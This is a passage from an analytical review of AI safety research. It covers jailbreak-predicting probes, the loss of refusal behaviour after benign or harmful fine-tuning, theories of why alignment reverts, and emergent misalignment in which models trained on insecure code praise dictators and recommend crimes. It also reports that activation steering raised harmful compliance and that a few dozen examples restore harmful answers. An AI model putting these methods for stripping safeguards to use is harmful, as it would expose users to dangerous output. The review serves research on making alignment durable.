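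Even deleting the weights behind harmful answers left the knowledge in the models. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples reconnected much of that knowledge to their output and largely restored the harmful answers, although some of these looked like instructions with little usable content. Emergent misalignment seems to depend on partly different weights, since the deletion reduced it only occasionally.

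### Predicting jailbreaks from activations

If a model's activations contain information that its first words don't, a probe might predict failures that output probabilities don't reveal. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 methods on 300 harmful requests. The researchers ran the attempts on five open models and trained probes to predict which would succeed, using only the activations at the last token of the prompt. Half the examples in each dataset were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

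On new attempts that used the same methods, probes that combined information from all layers were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. Probes were then trained on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested on the tenth, leaving out each method in turn. Their average accuracy on the method left out was typically below 70%, and many did worse than guessing. The probes transferred better only for a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

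An earlier version of the study, by Kirch, Field and Casper, covered only Gemma-7B-IT but shows the drop more clearly:

| Probe | Known methods | Methods left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% | 64% |
| Small neural network | 87% | 59% |

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt, and that no single feature indicates success for all of them. But the probes may also have learned to recognize the jailbreak methods. In the Gemma data, one method succeeded 83% of the time, while 26 of the 35 succeeded at most 10% of the time, and the activations clustered by method. A probe could therefore do well on known methods by identifying which one the prompt used, which wouldn't help it with a new method.

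That explanation is incomplete, because the probes also found features that affect the model's behavior. When the researchers shifted Gemma's activations in the direction that the neural-network probe associated with jailbreak success, harmful compliance rose from 17% to 74%. Shifting them the other way lowered it to 6%. But an unfamiliar jailbreak can work through a different feature.

High accuracy on balanced data can also be misleading when successful jailbreaks are rare. The median jailbreak method succeeded against Gemma 4% of the time. In 1,000 attempts at that rate, a probe that correctly classifies 80% of successes and 80% of failures would flag 32 of the 40 successes and 192 of the 960 failures, so only one flag in seven would be correct.

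Showing that a probe is better than output probabilities requires comparing the two on the same prompts, and beating a random guess isn't enough. Ri and colleagues came close to such a comparison with reasoning models, where a classifier using activations predicted refusal well and the first token predicted almost nothing. But the first token is a weak baseline. A tester who already has the jailbreak prompt can measure the elicitation probability directly by sampling a few answers to it. A probe's advantages are that it needs less compute and works before the model has written anything.

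It is much harder to predict from ordinary requests how a model will respond to a jailbreak nobody has tried. Probes transfer poorly to new jailbreak methods, which suggests that current ones can't be relied on for this, even when they have access to the jailbreak prompt.

### Equal probabilities and unequal recovery

The same output probability can come from different internal states, so activations and weights can still reveal differences that the probability doesn't show. In the formula for toxic neurons, a neuron's effect on a token's logit is its activation m times the strength e · v. Suppose a neuron in one network has a strength of 2 and an activation of 0.1, while a neuron in another has a strength of 0.2 and an activation of 1. Both add 0.2 to the logit of a harmful token, so if everything else is equal, the token has the same probability in both networks.

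If a new prompt or a little further training raises both activations by 1.4, the neuron's contribution in the first network rises to 3, which multiplies the token's odds by exp(2.8), or about 16. In the second network, the contribution rises only to 0.48, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. Training had mostly blocked the behavior in the first network and mostly removed it in the second, a difference that the original probability didn't show.

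*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) demonstrated a similar difference in trained networks. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose a capability, ideally leaving a network that behaves as if it had never learned the capability. The researchers trained student networks to match the output probabilities of such an ideal network, called the oracle. One student already had the unwanted capability, and another started from random weights.

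The researchers then trained all three networks for 500 steps on data that teach the capability. The student that once had the capability relearned it significantly faster than the oracle or the other student learned it. Both students had learned to imitate the same teacher, so the faster recovery most likely came from what remained in the first student's original weights.

The outputs matched closely but not exactly, and small differences on untested prompts might have distinguished the first student from the oracle. But a developer who compared only the measured outputs would have judged the student about as safe as the oracle, even though the student needed much less training to regain the capability.

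## Reversal of alignment by further fine-tuning

A model with no failures on a safety test can still lose most of its safety after a little fine-tuning on harmless data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used DPO to align Llama 3.1 8B until it answered none of the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, the set Qi and colleagues also used. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.0% with 100 examples and to 67.9% with 5,000.

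The true starting rate may be above 0%, since by the 3/n rule, no failures on 330 requests is compatible with an average rate of up to 0.9%. The measured rate also depends on the prompts. Another version of the model, which Guo and colleagues had aligned with SFT, scored 0% on HEx-PHI but answered 9.5% of the requests in a different collection, StrongReject.

The fine-tuning was also harsh, even though it used only 100 benign examples. It updated every weight in the model about 25 times, at a learning rate 50 times the one used for DPO. Guo and colleagues don't report the DPO model's general ability afterward, but they do for two versions aligned with SFT. Fine-tuning on the same 100 examples lowered one version's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66% to 52% and the other's from 63% to 47%. After 5,000 examples, both scored around 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.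 When the researchers instead used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, 100 examples did not lower MMLU accuracy in either version, and the attack success rates reached only 24.5% and 11.0%. Some of the lost safety in the harsher runs may therefore be part of a general loss of ability.

### The routing account

Earlier work attributed the loss of safety after fine-tuning on benign data to a minority of examples whose gradients (the weight changes they would produce) conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, using two measures of conflict. Attack success still reached 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Conflict usually made the damage worse but wasn't necessary for it.

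Guo and colleagues propose that alignment mainly teaches a network to connect its internal representation of a harmful request to a refusal, and that benign fine-tuning disturbs this last step. Part of their evidence comes from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. Its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, measures the response in the most sensitive direction. They estimated it from the gradients of the log probability of refusals. Alignment reduced the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then raised it 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, while a similar measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

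But this kind of sharpness depends on the residual probability. If a refusing token has probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to the token's logit is 1 − p, and the sharpness estimate uses squared gradients. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the squared gradient from 0.01 to 0.0001, even if nothing else changes. The flattening after alignment may therefore partly be the fall in residual probability, measured in another way, though that would not explain why fine-tuning sharpened only the last layers.

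Guo and colleagues also read refusal and compliance signals from the activations at each layer. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original margin between the two signals. A result this high was nearly guaranteed, because only a rescaling step and the output weights come after that layer. The smaller recovery from copying earlier layers is more informative.

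The SFT-aligned models regained their safety quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Without any further training, starting each answer with a refusal phrase cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed phrase adds no safety knowledge, so the relevant representations must have survived the fine-tuning.

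They probably survived, but they may not have come from alignment training. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a refusal phrase had much the same effect on base models without alignment training. The ten-example result has a similar gap, since Guo and colleagues don't report how many examples a model without the earlier alignment would have needed.

### Elasticity and the size of datasets

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer the more general explanation that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining because pretraining used far more data. They call this elasticity and derive it from data compression. If a model gives a text probability p, a suitable code can store the text in about −log₂(p) bits, so a text with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Training a model to make a dataset more probable is therefore equivalent to training it to compress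 the dataset.

Ji and colleagues treat pretraining, alignment and later fine-tuning as the joint compression of three datasets, in which each counts in proportion to its size. They prove that when the third dataset is small and grows slightly, the following holds up to a constant factor:

change in fit to alignment data = k × change in fit to pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. With ten trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 million of alignment, k is 100,000. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, in which the same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one.

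The amount of training data behind a behavior would matter because a fixed number of contrary examples makes up a larger share of a smaller dataset. If 10,000 examples determine how a model answers harmful requests and a billion determine some other habit, adding 100 contrary examples to each changes the first mixture by about 1% and the second by about 0.00001%.

But the theorem gives only the ratio between two changes, not the size of either. A model that compressed 10,000 refusals together with 100 ordinary answers would still refuse nearly every harmful request. Guo and colleagues aligned one version of Llama on about 10,000 refusals, yet fine-tuning it on 100 ordinary examples raised its attack success rate to 59.6%.

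The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that the theorem assumes a model trained on all three datasets together, while real training is sequential. Later fine-tuning uses neither the pretraining data nor the refusals, and its loss does not depend on how many there were. The theorem also assumes that answer frequencies in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory.

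They tested for two effects. The first, resistance, means that a model moves back toward its earlier behavior more easily than it moves away. They ran SFT in three equal parts, saved the model after each, and trained each saved version on answers written by the others. In all 27 comparisons, training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse. The closest pair of losses was 0.1719 and 0.1721, and the furthest apart was 0.2268 and 0.3229. However, the two directions used different text, and a model can reach a lower loss on text that is more predictable. If earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, the result would look the same.

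The other effect, rebound, is more directly relevant to residual probability. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Ranking the models by their starting scores would therefore have given the wrong order for their final safety. The same happened when they replaced safe and unsafe answers with positive and negative film reviews.

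That also fits the theory poorly. If dataset size is like the stiffness of a spring, more alignment data should make alignment harder to shift, not easier. Ji and colleagues explain the fast initial drop by the model's distance from its pretrained state, but that distance doesn't appear in the theorem. The theory fits better with two other results: the drop was faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama versions pretrained on more data. All these experiments used data that directly opposed the earlier training, so they are weaker evidence about benign fine-tuning.

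### Curvature and overlap

The compression theory says nothing about which new datasets are dangerous. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, look for the answer in the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. For small changes, they measure the loss of alignment as:

loss of alignment = ½ × Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here Δθ is the list of weight changes and F is the Fisher matrix for aligned answers. Moving a distance x along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λx². If x is 0.1, the increase is 5 when λ is 1,000 and 0.000005 when λ is 0.001. Springer and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the curvature. A random update to billions of weights would move very little along them, so it is puzzling that benign fine-tuning so often does harm.

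Their answer is that the path bends. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately:

Δθ = −t × g + ½t² × Hg

The gradient g is the slope of the new task's loss, and H describes how that slope changes as the weights move. Even if g is perpendicular to the sensitive directions, Hg may not be. In that case, movement into those directions grows as t², where t is training time. The loss of alignment depends on the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. With t⁴ growth, doubling the training time would multiply the loss of alignment by 16.

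The degradation is inevitable, as Springer and colleagues call it, only if Hg points into the sensitive directions. They did not measure this in language models because it requires too much computation, and they did not test whether alignment declines with the fourth power of time. The theory also cannot show whether a lower residual probability would help, because it describes how far a model departs from its starting behavior, and its main proofs assume that this behavior already matches the ideal.

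Springer and colleagues did test an overlap score, which puts the actual weight changes into the formula above after compressing them to a manageable size. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from those that did less harm. It missed one set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data, and with LoRA it showed no clear relationship to harm. The researchers present the score as a way to assess risk from the dataset alone, but the formula needs the weight changes from a finished training run. The score could therefore flag a model before anyone tests its answers, but only after it has been trained. The score also grows with the square of the size of the update, so it may partly measure how far the weights moved, regardless of direction.

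The study recorded harmfulness before fine-tuning for only two models, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen3-1.7B started at 1.24 and Llama-3.2-3B at 1.11. Full fine-tuning left Qwen more harmful than Llama on four of seven datasets and less harmful on the other three. Training on 100 grade-school math problems raised Qwen to 3.42 and Llama only to 1.38, while explicitly harmful examples raised them to 3.98 and 4.51. With LoRA, two of the benign datasets left Llama at 1.10, almost exactly where it started.

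### A formula that contains the residual probability

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how the probability of an aligned answer changes with each step of SFT. The simplest case has one-token answers and assumes that training on a token directly changes only that token's logit. If r is the residual probability and η is the learning rate, their result becomes:

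change in r = η × r × (1 − r) × [(1 − r) × G − r × B − D]

G measures how little the model's good answers vary. It is the sum of the squares of their probabilities, each conditional on the answer being good, so it equals 1 if the model always gives the same refusal and 0.1 if it gives ten different refusals equally often. B is the same quantity for bad answers. D is positive if the new data resemble the model's good answers more than its bad ones.

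Narrowness matters because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowers each token's logit in proportion to the token's current probability, while raising the logits of tokens in the data. If a model always refuses in the same way, nearly all of the decrease falls on one token. Huang and colleagues use "rebound force" for the combined effect of the G and B terms, and "driving force" for the effect of D.

Dividing both sides by r × (1 − r) gives the change in the log odds of a bad answer, which is η times the bracketed term. When r is small, that term is close to G − D and hardly depends on r. A lower residual probability therefore means the log odds must rise further before bad answers become common, but it does not slow the rise.

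Suppose the new data are neutral, so D is zero. One model has a residual probability of one in a million and a single fixed refusal. A second model has a residual probability of one in a thousand and ten equally likely refusals. To reach a failure rate of 1%, the first model's log odds must rise by 9.2 and the second's by 2.3. But the first model's log odds rise ten times as fast, so if G stays constant, it reaches 1% in 40% of the time the second model takes, despite starting with a residual probability 1,000 times lower.

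In a real network, training on one token also affects other tokens in other contexts. The full formula represents these effects with a matrix that Huang and colleagues say is too large to measure in a language model. They also assume that the pattern of effects stays fairly stable, and they derive the two forces only for SFT. Their experiments therefore test the direction of the predicted changes, not their size.

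To vary how narrow the refusals were, they trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of answers to the HEx-PHI requests: one fixed refusal, ten fixed refusals, safe answers written by another model, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. They then fine-tuned the models on either harmful answers or Alpaca. At the same measured safety rate, models trained on narrower refusals lost safety faster with both kinds of data.

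This is good evidence that the sampled failure rate is not enough to predict durability. It is weaker evidence about residual probability on individual prompts, because two models with the same average rate can have very different elicitation probabilities. Huang and colleagues also used the same HEx-PHI requests for both safety training and testing.

Another of their experiments provides the comparison missing from the recovery results. They gave models different amounts of safety training, reversed it until each model's safety rate was within half a percentage point of its original value, and then repeated the safety training. Models that had received more safety training the first time relearned faster. Some effect of that training had therefore survived the reversal, even though it was no longer detectable in the safety rate.

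Log probabilities did show traces of the earlier training. In one set of runs with Gemma 2 2B, the original safe answers had an average log probability per token of −1.38 in the starting model and −1.04 in the model with the most earlier training, so each token was on average about 1.4 times as likely in the second model. Huang and colleagues point out that a pull toward the pretraining distribution can't by itself explain why these traces remain.

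The 0% in the opening example came from 330 answers, too few to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 0.9% from one in a million. If every request had the same failure rate, going from 0.9% to 67% would raise the log odds by 5.4, or about 0.2 per update over 25 updates. Going from one in a million to 67% would raise them by 14.5, or about 0.6 per update.

### Similarity between old and new data

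In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that safety is more fragile when the fine-tuning data resemble the data used for alignment. Because developers rarely publish their alignment data, they built their own aligned models from the base version of Llama 2 7B. They mixed ordinary instruction data with up to 7,774 safety examples, and chose some subsets of the safety examples for high or low similarity to the later fine-tuning data. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between a model's internal activations for the two sets of examples.

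The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries:

| Safety examples in alignment | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000, high similarity | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000, low similarity | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000, high similarity | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
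| 5,000, low similarity | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

In these rows, a lower starting rate always goes with a lower final rate. This is the best result for residual probability as a predictor in any of these studies, but the models with lower starting rates had mostly also seen more safety examples, so either could explain the order. Fine-tuning on Alpaca also removed much of the advantage, reducing the difference in log odds between the first and last rows from 3.9 to 1.0.

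The effect of similarity is easier to isolate because the paired subsets are the same size and start at nearly the same rate. High similarity added 3 to 7 percentage points after benign fine-tuning. The 10.3-point difference that Hsiung and colleagues emphasize comes from runs that also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data as a defense.

Not all of these differences are reliable. The reported rates appear to be percentages of 300 requests, and at that sample size a 5-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error if we treat the two measurements as independent. There are also exceptions to the pattern. With 1,000 safety examples, the random subset did worse after fine-tuning on Alpaca (56.3%) than the high-similarity one. After fine-tuning on explicitly harmful data, the model with 5,000 low-similarity examples ended at 69.7%, compared with 67.0% for its high-similarity counterpart.

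### How long different kinds of alignment last

Guo and colleagues' results allow a small comparison of alignment methods on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are attack success rates on HEx-PHI, and the last column uses LoRA instead of full fine-tuning:

| Version | Before | 100 benign examples | 5,000 benign examples | 100 with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% |
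| SFT on 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% |
| SFT on about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% |
| DPO | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% | Not reported |

After 100 examples, the DPO version falls between the two SFT versions, and after 5,000 it matches the larger one. The results show no sign that preference training made refusals last longer, though the versions also differ in their data and training settings.

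The starting rate did not predict the outcome. Three versions that started at 0% ended up to 26 points apart, and with LoRA, the version that started with the highest rate ended with the lowest. In the same test on Qwen 2.5 7B, full fine-tuning on 100 examples raised the original model's rate from 7.3% to 63.6%, while the two SFT versions rose from 0% to 72.4% and 67.5%. A few extra safety examples can evidently push the measured rate to zero without making the model any more durable. This doesn't contradict the pattern in Hsiung and colleagues' table, where starting rates ranged from 3% to 63%, because a difference that large may be informative in a way that a difference between 0% and 6% is not.

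Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, studied how training on harmful answers misaligns models and how well later training restores their safety. They tested six fine-tuning methods on four chat models from different developers. Before any harmful training, Gemma 2 strongly resisted unsafe requests, while Mistral was highly vulnerable to them. Gemma 2 was also the hardest to misalign, and only one of the six methods worked on it. At this extreme, a low initial rate of unsafe answers did go with more durable alignment.

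But once training had misaligned the models, most of their initial differences across categories of harm disappeared. The four models also differ in architecture, pretraining and alignment, any of which could explain Gemma 2's resistance.

DPO was generally the best method for restoring safety to Llama 3.1 models, except those misaligned by two of the other methods, but it somewhat reduced their general ability. Zhang and colleagues did not compare how well the safety restored by each method survived further harmful training. They did alternate harmful and safety training for five rounds, using one method other than DPO throughout, and both kinds of training gradually became less effective. They did not test RLHF because of its cost, so the study does not show whether alignment by RLHF lasts longer than alignment by SFT or DPO.

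### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these six studies separates residual probability from the other possible causes. All six scored sampled answers before fine-tuning, but none estimated failure rates too small for the sample to reveal. The comparisons between different starting rates also varied the amount of safety training or the model itself. The comparisons at equal starting rates show that other factors matter, but don't show that residual probability is irrelevant.

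A better experiment would change only the residual probability. Researchers could add a fixed vector to the activations of several copies of one aligned model, along the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. They could adjust the vector's strength in each copy to set the average elicitation probability on a group of requests to 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶, without changing any trained weights. They would need importance sampling to confirm the smallest probability. Then they would fine-tune all the copies on the same benign data, gently enough to preserve general ability, and record how many updates each took to reach failure rates of 1% and 50% on requests absent from the training data.

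A second set of models would have the same residual probability but be trained differently, such as with SFT or DPO, few or many safety examples, and narrow or varied refusals. The vector could again set this probability to the same value in every model, say 10⁻⁴. Repeating each kind of training several times would show how much of the variation was due to chance.

If the log odds rose at the same speed in every copy in the first set, each hundredfold reduction in residual probability would delay failure by the same number of updates, so developers could make a model's safety more durable by reducing residual probability further. If the copies failed at nearly the same time, reducing it would offer little protection. The second set would show whether residual probability is useful for comparing models. Lowering it could make a given model more durable, yet it could still be a poor predictor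 of which models fail first if models with different histories lost their safety at very different speeds.

The added vector would not perfectly replace training, because it also changes the activations used to compute later updates. Researchers could check for this effect by repeating the first set with a different way of shifting the odds, such as a fixed change to the logits of tokens that begin a refusal.

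## Emergent misalignment and the model's starting rate

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected and 6% of the time on 48 they had registered in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes their control experiment, in which training on the same code caused much less misalignment when the code was presented as material for a security course.

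Before fine-tuning, a model already gives misaligned answers at some rate, usually low. This starting rate is a form of residual probability, and several studies can be used to test directly whether it predicts emergent misalignment.

### Forecasting emergence before training

For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues collected results from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), deception and power-seeking. They did not train every model on every dataset. Ten datasets contained subtly bad answers in a single field, such as overconfident financial predictions, and six contained correct factual answers. The other 16 came from two ordinary training collections, and most of these datasets had bad examples mixed in. The researchers measured each failure mode with the forced-choice questions described earlier.

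They count a failure mode as having emerged only if the rise in misaligned choices passes two tests. It must be statistically significant in a paired test, which compares the model's answers to each of the 200 questions before and after fine-tuning. It must also exceed the drift that harmless training causes in the same model. Chen and colleagues measured this drift with the six factual datasets and set a floor for each model and failure mode:

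floor = average drift + K × standard deviation of the drift

K was chosen for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless training runs would exceed the floor, which is the average increase from harmless training plus K standard deviations. If harmless training raises a model's rate of deceptive choices by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2, another dataset would have to raise the rate by more than 0.8 points to exceed the floor.

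Their forecaster, the simple statistical model mentioned earlier, is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted signals to get the log odds of emergence. It uses four signals:

- The base rate is how often the failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- The starting rate is how often the target model picks the misaligned option before fine-tuning.
- The coherence score is a language model's rating of how consistently the dataset pushes toward the failure mode.
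- The breadth score is the highest coherence score the dataset gets for any failure mode.

Chen and colleagues fitted the forecaster to results from the 12 weaker models, then tested it on 426 cases involving the five strongest models and datasets that were also new to it.

The starting rate alone had an AUROC of 0.410, which is worse than guessing, while the full forecaster reached 0.801. Reversing the starting rate's ranking would give 0.590, still well below the 0.713 from the failure mode's base rate alone. In the full forecaster, a one-standard-deviation increase in the starting rate multiplies the odds of emergence by exp(−0.19), or about 0.83. A one-standard-deviation increase in breadth multiplies them by exp(2.40), or about 11. However, breadth and coherence overlap so much that their separate weights mean little.

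Even the small negative weight on the starting rate is uncertain. It is significant (p = 0.003) if we treat all 2,336 training cases as independent. But cases that share a dataset tend to turn out alike, so they carry less information than the same number of independent cases would. When Chen and colleagues grouped the cases by dataset, the p-value rose to 0.086.

The next table shows how well three versions of the forecaster rank the test cases, first all together and then within each failure mode. The last row is slightly below 0.801 because this version used less training data.

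| Signals used | AUROC, all cases | AUROC within a failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Base rate and starting rate | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 |

The starting rate appears to help rank cases within a failure mode, although Chen and colleagues write that all of this ability comes from reading the dataset. The base rate is the same for every case within a failure mode, so the rise from 0.500 to 0.700 in their figures must come from the starting rate. However, the test has only five starting rates per failure mode, one for each model, so ranking cases by starting rate amounts to ranking five models. Those models also differ in size, developer and training, and they did not all receive the same datasets.

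Any starting rate is also limited in what it could explain, because it stays the same whichever dataset the developer chooses. In the training cases, differences between failure modes accounted for 8% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models within a failure mode accounted for another 19%. Even a perfect rule based on the model and the failure mode could therefore have explained only about a quarter of the variation. Datasets accounted for 33%, and the rest depended on the combination of model and dataset, or on noise.

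### How pooling reverses the sign

Across failure modes, Chen and colleagues found that a higher starting rate went with more emergence. Within a single failure mode, it went with less. The following invented results show how both can be true. Each row represents 100 fine-tuning runs:

| Failure mode | Model | Starting rate | Runs with emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | A | 0.5% | 15 |
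| Power-seeking | B | 1% | 5 |
| Sycophancy | A | 4% | 60 |
| Sycophancy | B | 8% | 40 |

For both sycophancy and power-seeking, the model with the higher starting rate shows less emergence. But sycophancy starts higher than power-seeking and also emerges more easily, so ranking all 400 runs together by starting rate gives an AUROC of 0.69. The same ranking gives 0.40 within sycophancy and 0.36 within power-seeking. The pooled score reflects only that some failure modes are more common than others, both before and after training, so a developer who already knows that sycophancy is common can't use it to learn more about a particular model.

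The pooled pattern isn't dependable either. In the test on the five strongest models, treating higher starting rates as riskier would have done worse than guessing, even with all the failure modes pooled.

Chen and colleagues call the negative relationship between starting rate and emergence within a failure mode "largely mechanical", because they score emergence as a gain over the starting rate. Suppose a dataset brings every model's rate of sycophantic choices to 10%. Model A starts at 2% and gains 8 points, while model B starts at 9% and gains 1. If a gain must be at least 2 points to count as emergence, only model A counts, so a low starting rate seems to be a risk factor. Yet both models end up equally sycophantic, and a developer deciding whether to release one would care about that final rate rather than the gain.

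This isn't a ceiling effect. Starting rates were typically around 3%, which leaves plenty of room for an increase.

Nor is it likely to be mainly an error in measuring the starting rate, because the starting rate cancels out of the second test. Both the rise and the average harmless drift are differences from the same starting rate, so the test is equivalent to this:

final rate > average final rate after harmless training + K × standard deviation

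A model with a higher starting rate will usually have a higher rate after harmless training, so a harmful dataset has to raise its rate higher to pass the floor. Its rate probably also varies more between runs, which raises the floor further. The scoring can therefore explain much of the negative relationship, but we can't tell how much without comparing starting rates with final rates.

### Whether better-aligned models fall further

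Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that models with better initial alignment lost more of it. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and separate copies on secure code for comparison. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein define emergent misalignment as a significant gap between the scores of the insecure-code and secure-code copies.

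Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a significant gap in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. Across the open models, initial alignment correlated at −0.60 with the change in alignment during training on insecure code, and controlling for model size did not alter this.

A correlation like this can come from arithmetic alone. The change is the final score minus the starting score, so it contains the starting score with a minus sign. If the starting and final scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of ρ with each other, then:

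correlation of starting score and change = −√((1 − ρ)/2)

If the starting and final scores were equally spread out and unrelated, the correlation between starting score and change in score would be −0.71. With the same equal spread, a result of −0.60 implies a correlation between starting and final scores (ρ) of 0.28, so the better-aligned models would have fallen further but still tended to finish ahead. If the final scores were twice as spread out as the starting ones, −0.60 would imply a ρ of about −0.23, and the better-aligned models would tend to finish behind. We therefore can't tell from the reported correlation alone whether the better-aligned models tended to finish ahead or behind.

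The scale's lower limit of 0 could add to the effect, because a model that starts at 9 can lose more points than one that starts at 4. Four of the open models were base models, which we expect to start lower.

The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.002 suggests. That is roughly the value from treating the study's 23 training runs as independent, but two runs of the same model share a starting score. A correlation of −0.60 across 12 independent models would have a p-value of about 0.04.

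Schreiber and Goldstein provide a better test in an appendix. They measure the gap between the insecure and secure copies, which start from the same model, so the starting score cancels out. Initial alignment had a correlation of only −0.15 with this gap (p = 0.50). They conclude that well-aligned models may lose more alignment in any fine-tuning, with insecure code adding a roughly constant amount of harm. The arithmetic of change scores would produce the same pattern, since it affects both copies equally. Under either explanation, the −0.60 correlation is not evidence about emergent misalignment in particular. But with so few runs, the 95% interval around −0.15 extends from about −0.5 to 0.3, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

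Comparing base models with their aligned versions gives another view of the same question. The figures show how many points lower the insecure copy scored than the secure one in each run:

| Model family | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.34, 2.29 | 3.06, 4.42 |
| Llama 70B (3.1 base, 3.3 tuned) | 0.99, 2.06 | 0.33, −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.34, 1.00 | 0.29, 0.24 |
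| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 (one run) | 0.22, 0.18 |

Alignment training was associated with a larger effect in DeepSeek and a smaller one in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The differences in the other two families are small. If better initial alignment generally made models more vulnerable, the instruction-tuned versions should have fared worse in every family.

The length of training had a clearer effect. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the copy trained on insecure code had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 without a significant loss of alignment compared with the copy trained on secure code. The large gaps in the table developed later. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default reduced the gap from 2.38 points to 0.56 while keeping nearly all of the coding behavior. The starting rate is the same within each of these comparisons, so it can't predict the difference.

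The choice of data also mattered. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became significantly misaligned on the same sentences. This is partly because some of the sentences concern human safety, which is closely related to medical advice.

### Leaving out safety training

A cleaner test would take two versions of one model with different starting rates and fine-tune both in the same way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. It compared the ordinary safety-trained GPT-4o with a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request and which scored 7% for misalignment before any further training. After fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, the two versions became misaligned to a similar degree, so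 the higher starting rate made little difference.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. When Wang and colleagues rewarded two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that starting behavior matters more when a model learns from its own answers. This is consistent with reinforcement learning acting directly only on answers the model generates. If one version gives a malicious answer once in 50 tries and another once in 5,000, 1,000 training samples would contain about 20 malicious answers from the first and probably none from the second. In SFT, the developer supplies the bad answers, so both versions learn from the same number.

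Of two versions of GPT-4o, only the one with the higher starting rate became more misaligned under harmless training. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only version on benign answers written by people, its misalignment rose to as much as three times the original 7%. Most of its bad answers were of kinds it had given before, such as unprompted recommendations of suicide, insults and reckless instructions. The safety-trained version stayed below 1% on the same data once the researchers excluded versions that had become incoherent. The increase in the helpful-only model looks more like an existing fault being amplified than emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether the same thing happens in other slightly misaligned models.

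### A persona that is already there

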